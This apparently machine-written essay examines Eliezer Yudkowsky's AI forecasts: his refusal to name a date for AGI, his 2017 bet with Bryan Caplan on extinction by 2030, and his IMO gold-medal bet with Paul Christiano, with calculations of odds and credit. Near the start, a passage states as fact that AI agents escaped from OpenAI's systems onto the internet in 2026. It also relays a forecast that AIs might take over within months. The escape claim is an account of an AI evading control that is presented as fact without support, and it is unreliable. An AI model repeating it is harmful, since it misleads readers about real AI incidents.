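Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a claim about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence, not about when someone will. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2021, when he wrote that people had foreseen nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

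Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of a year in which AI agents had learned to do programming jobs that take people hours and had escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet. The review gives no date for AGI. As of early December, no public response from Yudkowsky to the shortened forecasts of November 2026 had been found.

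Those forecasts are at least as short as any he had given. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several made after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky had named on Bankless as his main technical opponent, now thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said "at least the better part of a decade". These people were forecasting different events, and Yudkowsky's numbers are for extinction, which he thinks comes last. Even so, the range he gave in 2024 would no longer stand out as unusually short.

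The situation in November 2026 also tests the fire-alarm essay, in which Yudkowsky wrote that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. He allowed that in the last few years or months before AGI, the signs might become so blatant that people would dare to say "ten years". People now give much shorter estimates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in the US government, reported that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. The fear of looking foolish has largely gone, but, as he predicted, people still don't agree that AGI is near, and one section of Mowshowitz's survey is headed "There Are Many Skeptics". Yudkowsky had also imagined sceptics shortly before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do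 both, so the public has had more visible warning than he pictured.

### Whether the refusal can be wrong

Yudkowsky warns that the end is probably near but won't name a year, so apart from his bets, which do have dates, he has said little that events could contradict before 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes a median forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* traces it from 2027 in the summer of 2024 to 2028 the following April, and then to December 2030 by January 2026. Readers can see that his median moved almost four years in about eighteen months and judge him for it, favorably or not, which they cannot do with Yudkowsky.

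He put a version of this objection into his own 2021 dialogue. The Open Philanthropy character asks why Yudkowsky's demand for bold near-term predictions doesn't apply to Yudkowsky himself, since he must have a median too. Yudkowsky replies that these probabilities are intuitive and that nobody should expect them to be very good. The reply is consistent in itself, but he also relies on those intuitions. In the 2021 chat, short timelines were part of his case that AGI would spread before anyone could make it safe. On Bankless he said he had some idea of what he would do about AI with more time, but wasn't sure enough time was left.

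His better answer is that people can choose a policy without knowing when AGI will arrive. In the fire-alarm essay, he borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of astronomers spotting an alien ship due to land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it that day. Waiting for a clearer date is a mistake if none will come. He recalls that in MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He therefore advises people without special knowledge to adopt a policy that works with at most two years' warning. He also suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine everyone on Earth agreeing on the odds of AGI and the right response to them. If acting now would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not the reason for their hesitation.

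This is convincing for research, which can start early with little sacrifice, but less so for drastic measures such as halting AI development. Suppose a year's halt is justified only if AGI has at least a 5% chance of arriving that year. With a constant yearly chance, a median wait of ten years gives 6.7% and a median wait of thirty gives 2.3%, so the decision depends on the median, which he won't give. Yudkowsky could reply that 2.3% a year is far too much when everyone's life is at stake. That reply would rely on his confidence that AGI would kill everyone, and the date would hardly matter.

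A forecaster can also give a number and still take the uncertainty seriously. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, but he insists that "we don't know" and cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. Yudkowsky's two-year rule is about how much warning people will get, which may be far less than the time they have. Someone who confused the two would drop the slow projects, which would matter most if AGI took until 2038.

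## What has he bet on, and what do the bets show?

Two of Yudkowsky's public bets are about what AI will do by a certain date. In January 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030, and that bet is still running. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano gave different odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky won that bet.

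### The end of the world by 2030

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) sets out the terms of their bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI", meaning roughly AI outside human control, has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan thought the fear of AI fanciful, but Yudkowsky was impressed that Caplan had never lost a public bet.

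Caplan wins if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface when the bet ends, whatever else has happened. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world, but not if somebody builds an AGI and turns it loose, and it kills everyone. If the world looks normal then, Yudkowsky can't argue that it is a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving everybody.

Caplan, the sceptic, has to pay first, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to pay him afterwards. Yudkowsky can spend the money in the meantime, and he owes Caplan double if the world still exists in 2030. The risk for Caplan is that Yudkowsky won't pay. Ted Sanders, a commenter under Caplan's announcement, thought the value of the bet depended mostly on whether both men would remember it then and bother to settle.

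Yudkowsky's stated motive was partly a joke. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". In a comment, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, so he wanted to set a man who always won against a man who always lost, with Caplan winning only if the world survived. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". When Scott Alexander cited it in *Biological Anchors* as Yudkowsky giving even odds on 2030, he added "albeit not totally seriously". But Yudkowsky also wrote that people might draw conclusions from what he had chosen to ask for. His gut feeling was that the most he could reasonably request from Caplan's luck was for the world to last until 2030.

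One of the bets he lost in 2016 is arguably better evidence of how he forecasts AI, since he had real money on it. He bet that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, taking the same side as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who had unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. AlphaGo won, so in this case he had underestimated AI.

### What the odds imply

Suppose Yudkowsky gives a probability *p* that AI will end the world before 2030. He keeps Caplan's $100 in any case, and he expects to pay out $200 with probability 1 − *p*. If money earned nothing, he would break even at *p* = 50%, which is where the "even odds" come from. But he has the $100 for 13 years. If it earns a return of *r* a year after inflation, he breaks even at

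*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ ÷ 2

At 3% a year, the $100 grows to about $147 and the break-even probability falls to about 27%. At 4%, the break-even probability is 17%. At about 5.5%, it is zero, because the $100 has become $200 and Yudkowsky could repay Caplan without losing money even if he were certain the world would survive. Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, but he thought it was fine if the purpose was for two prominent intellectuals to go on record.

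Yudkowsky plainly did not take the bet purely for profit, since the sum was small, he enjoyed the joke, and he hoped to lose. Someone who thought extinction by 2030 had a 10% chance could have made the same bet for similar reasons. Even if he had bet purely for profit, it would show only that his probability of extinction by 2030 was above some threshold between zero and 50%, depending on what he could earn on $100 or would pay to borrow it.

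In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) argues that people who share Yudkowsky's fears should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly sure of the date. But someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 30% still expects to repay the loan, and would be foolish to borrow more than they could afford. Caplan also announces that Greg Colbourn has taken the same bet as Yudkowsky, receiving $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 due on 1 January 2030. Because this bet has under four years to run, interest explains much less of the price than it does in Yudkowsky's. At a real interest rate of 3%, Colbourn breaks even only if he puts the chance of extinction by then at about 44%.

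The bet with Caplan is also a poor guide to when Yudkowsky expects AGI, because it concerns extinction. AGI could arrive in 2027 and a superintelligence could run the world by 2029, and Caplan would still win if people were alive on New Year's Day 2030. Yudkowsky's probability for AGI by 2030 must be at least as high as his probability for extinction by AGI by then, but it could be far higher. For example, if he put extinction at 27% and thought any AGI built before 2030 had a 75% chance of killing everyone by the deadline (both figures are illustrative), he would be giving AGI a 36% chance of arriving before 2030.

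A commenter who signs as entirelyuseless described an older bet under Caplan's announcement. He wrote that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring returns on the $10, Yudkowsky should expect to lose money if he gives that outcome more than a 1% chance. Those odds suggest he was very confident about what such an AI would do, but the bet has no deadline, so it doesn't show when he expected anyone to build one.

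### A gold medal by 2025

The bet with Christiano came out of an argument about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In September 2021, the two disagreed about whether economic growth would speed up first (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, so that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people with Christiano's views as surprised by events without making predictions of his own, and asked for bets about 2025.

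Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on any bets. Yudkowsky listed several things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run. Neither was a practical bet. If the four-year doubling never happened, Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world was already close, and Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was "kind of unsatisfying".

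The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of them win gold. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky thought that was too low and said "at least 16%", though he acknowledged that he had not studied the question closely. Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach and gave 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking through recent Olympiad papers and seeing that four solved problems had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered.

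In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. They bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", and if none did, Christiano would get an eighth of a bit. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if he was right, but then settled on treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

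In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver medal, but they took two to three days of computing and needed experts to translate the problems into formal language. A year later two companies reached gold with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, relayed OpenAI's announcement on 19 July that its experimental model had reached gold under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs and agreed on 35 points out of 42. Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. Both models solved the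 first five problems and failed on the sixth, and the cutoff for gold was 35 points.

Christiano had explained beforehand how he would judge the result, in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Companies could grade their own entries if the marks looked defensible, but they could not adjust a system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would give them the benefit of the doubt if they made the attempt within a week of the contest. He also noted that Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself had meant an AI built before the July 2025 contest. The July results met both versions. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

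In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Mowshowitz (2025) thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which no AI solved. That fairly reflects how Christiano understood the contest, and his 4% forecast for that problem held up. But he lost the bet, because he had agreed to score it on whether an AI won a gold medal.

### How much credit the medal earns

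A forecaster who gave an event a higher probability than a rival deserves more trust once it happens, in proportion to the ratio of the two probabilities:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, and someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much would still trust him twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is equivalent to his eighth of a bit. About eight results without a gold would cancel one win for Yudkowsky. Starting from equal trust, Yudkowsky would need three or four wins like this in a row to deserve ten times as much trust as Christiano.

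A factor of two is probably too large. Christiano told readers to double Yudkowsky's weight if he won, but withdrew the advice when a commenter objected that about 1.05 would be more sensible. The calculation assumes that each probability reflects a forecaster's whole way of thinking about AI, but Yudkowsky got his by doubling a number on a website, and Christiano was guessing about a field he had never worked in. Christiano later pointed out that within a week he had gone from thinking gold was out of reach to giving it 8%, without seeing any new progress in AI. He took this as a sign that he had misjudged how hard Olympiad problems are, which is a different mistake from misjudging AI. But he added that public progress in AI mathematics had since been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

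Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten him by a factor of about three, a wider margin than his over Christiano. Such forecasters may not have been rare, since one commenter on the 2022 post believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%.

The medal also depended partly on which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which put five of the problems at 25 or below, or easy to medium, and the sixth at 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had so few hard problems. DeepMind's 2024 system had already solved a problem rated 40, so Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed greater reliability but little new ability. On a more typical exam with two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four, which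 would have won gold in some years but not others.

The result was evidence for Yudkowsky's views on AGI. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said it might also raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depends more on where people put their effort than on smoothly scaling up models. The way it happened gives less support to the second change, because progress, though much faster than either man had thought likely, did not come in a single leap. Both companies used general language models, and the gold came a year after a silver. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters' median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024.
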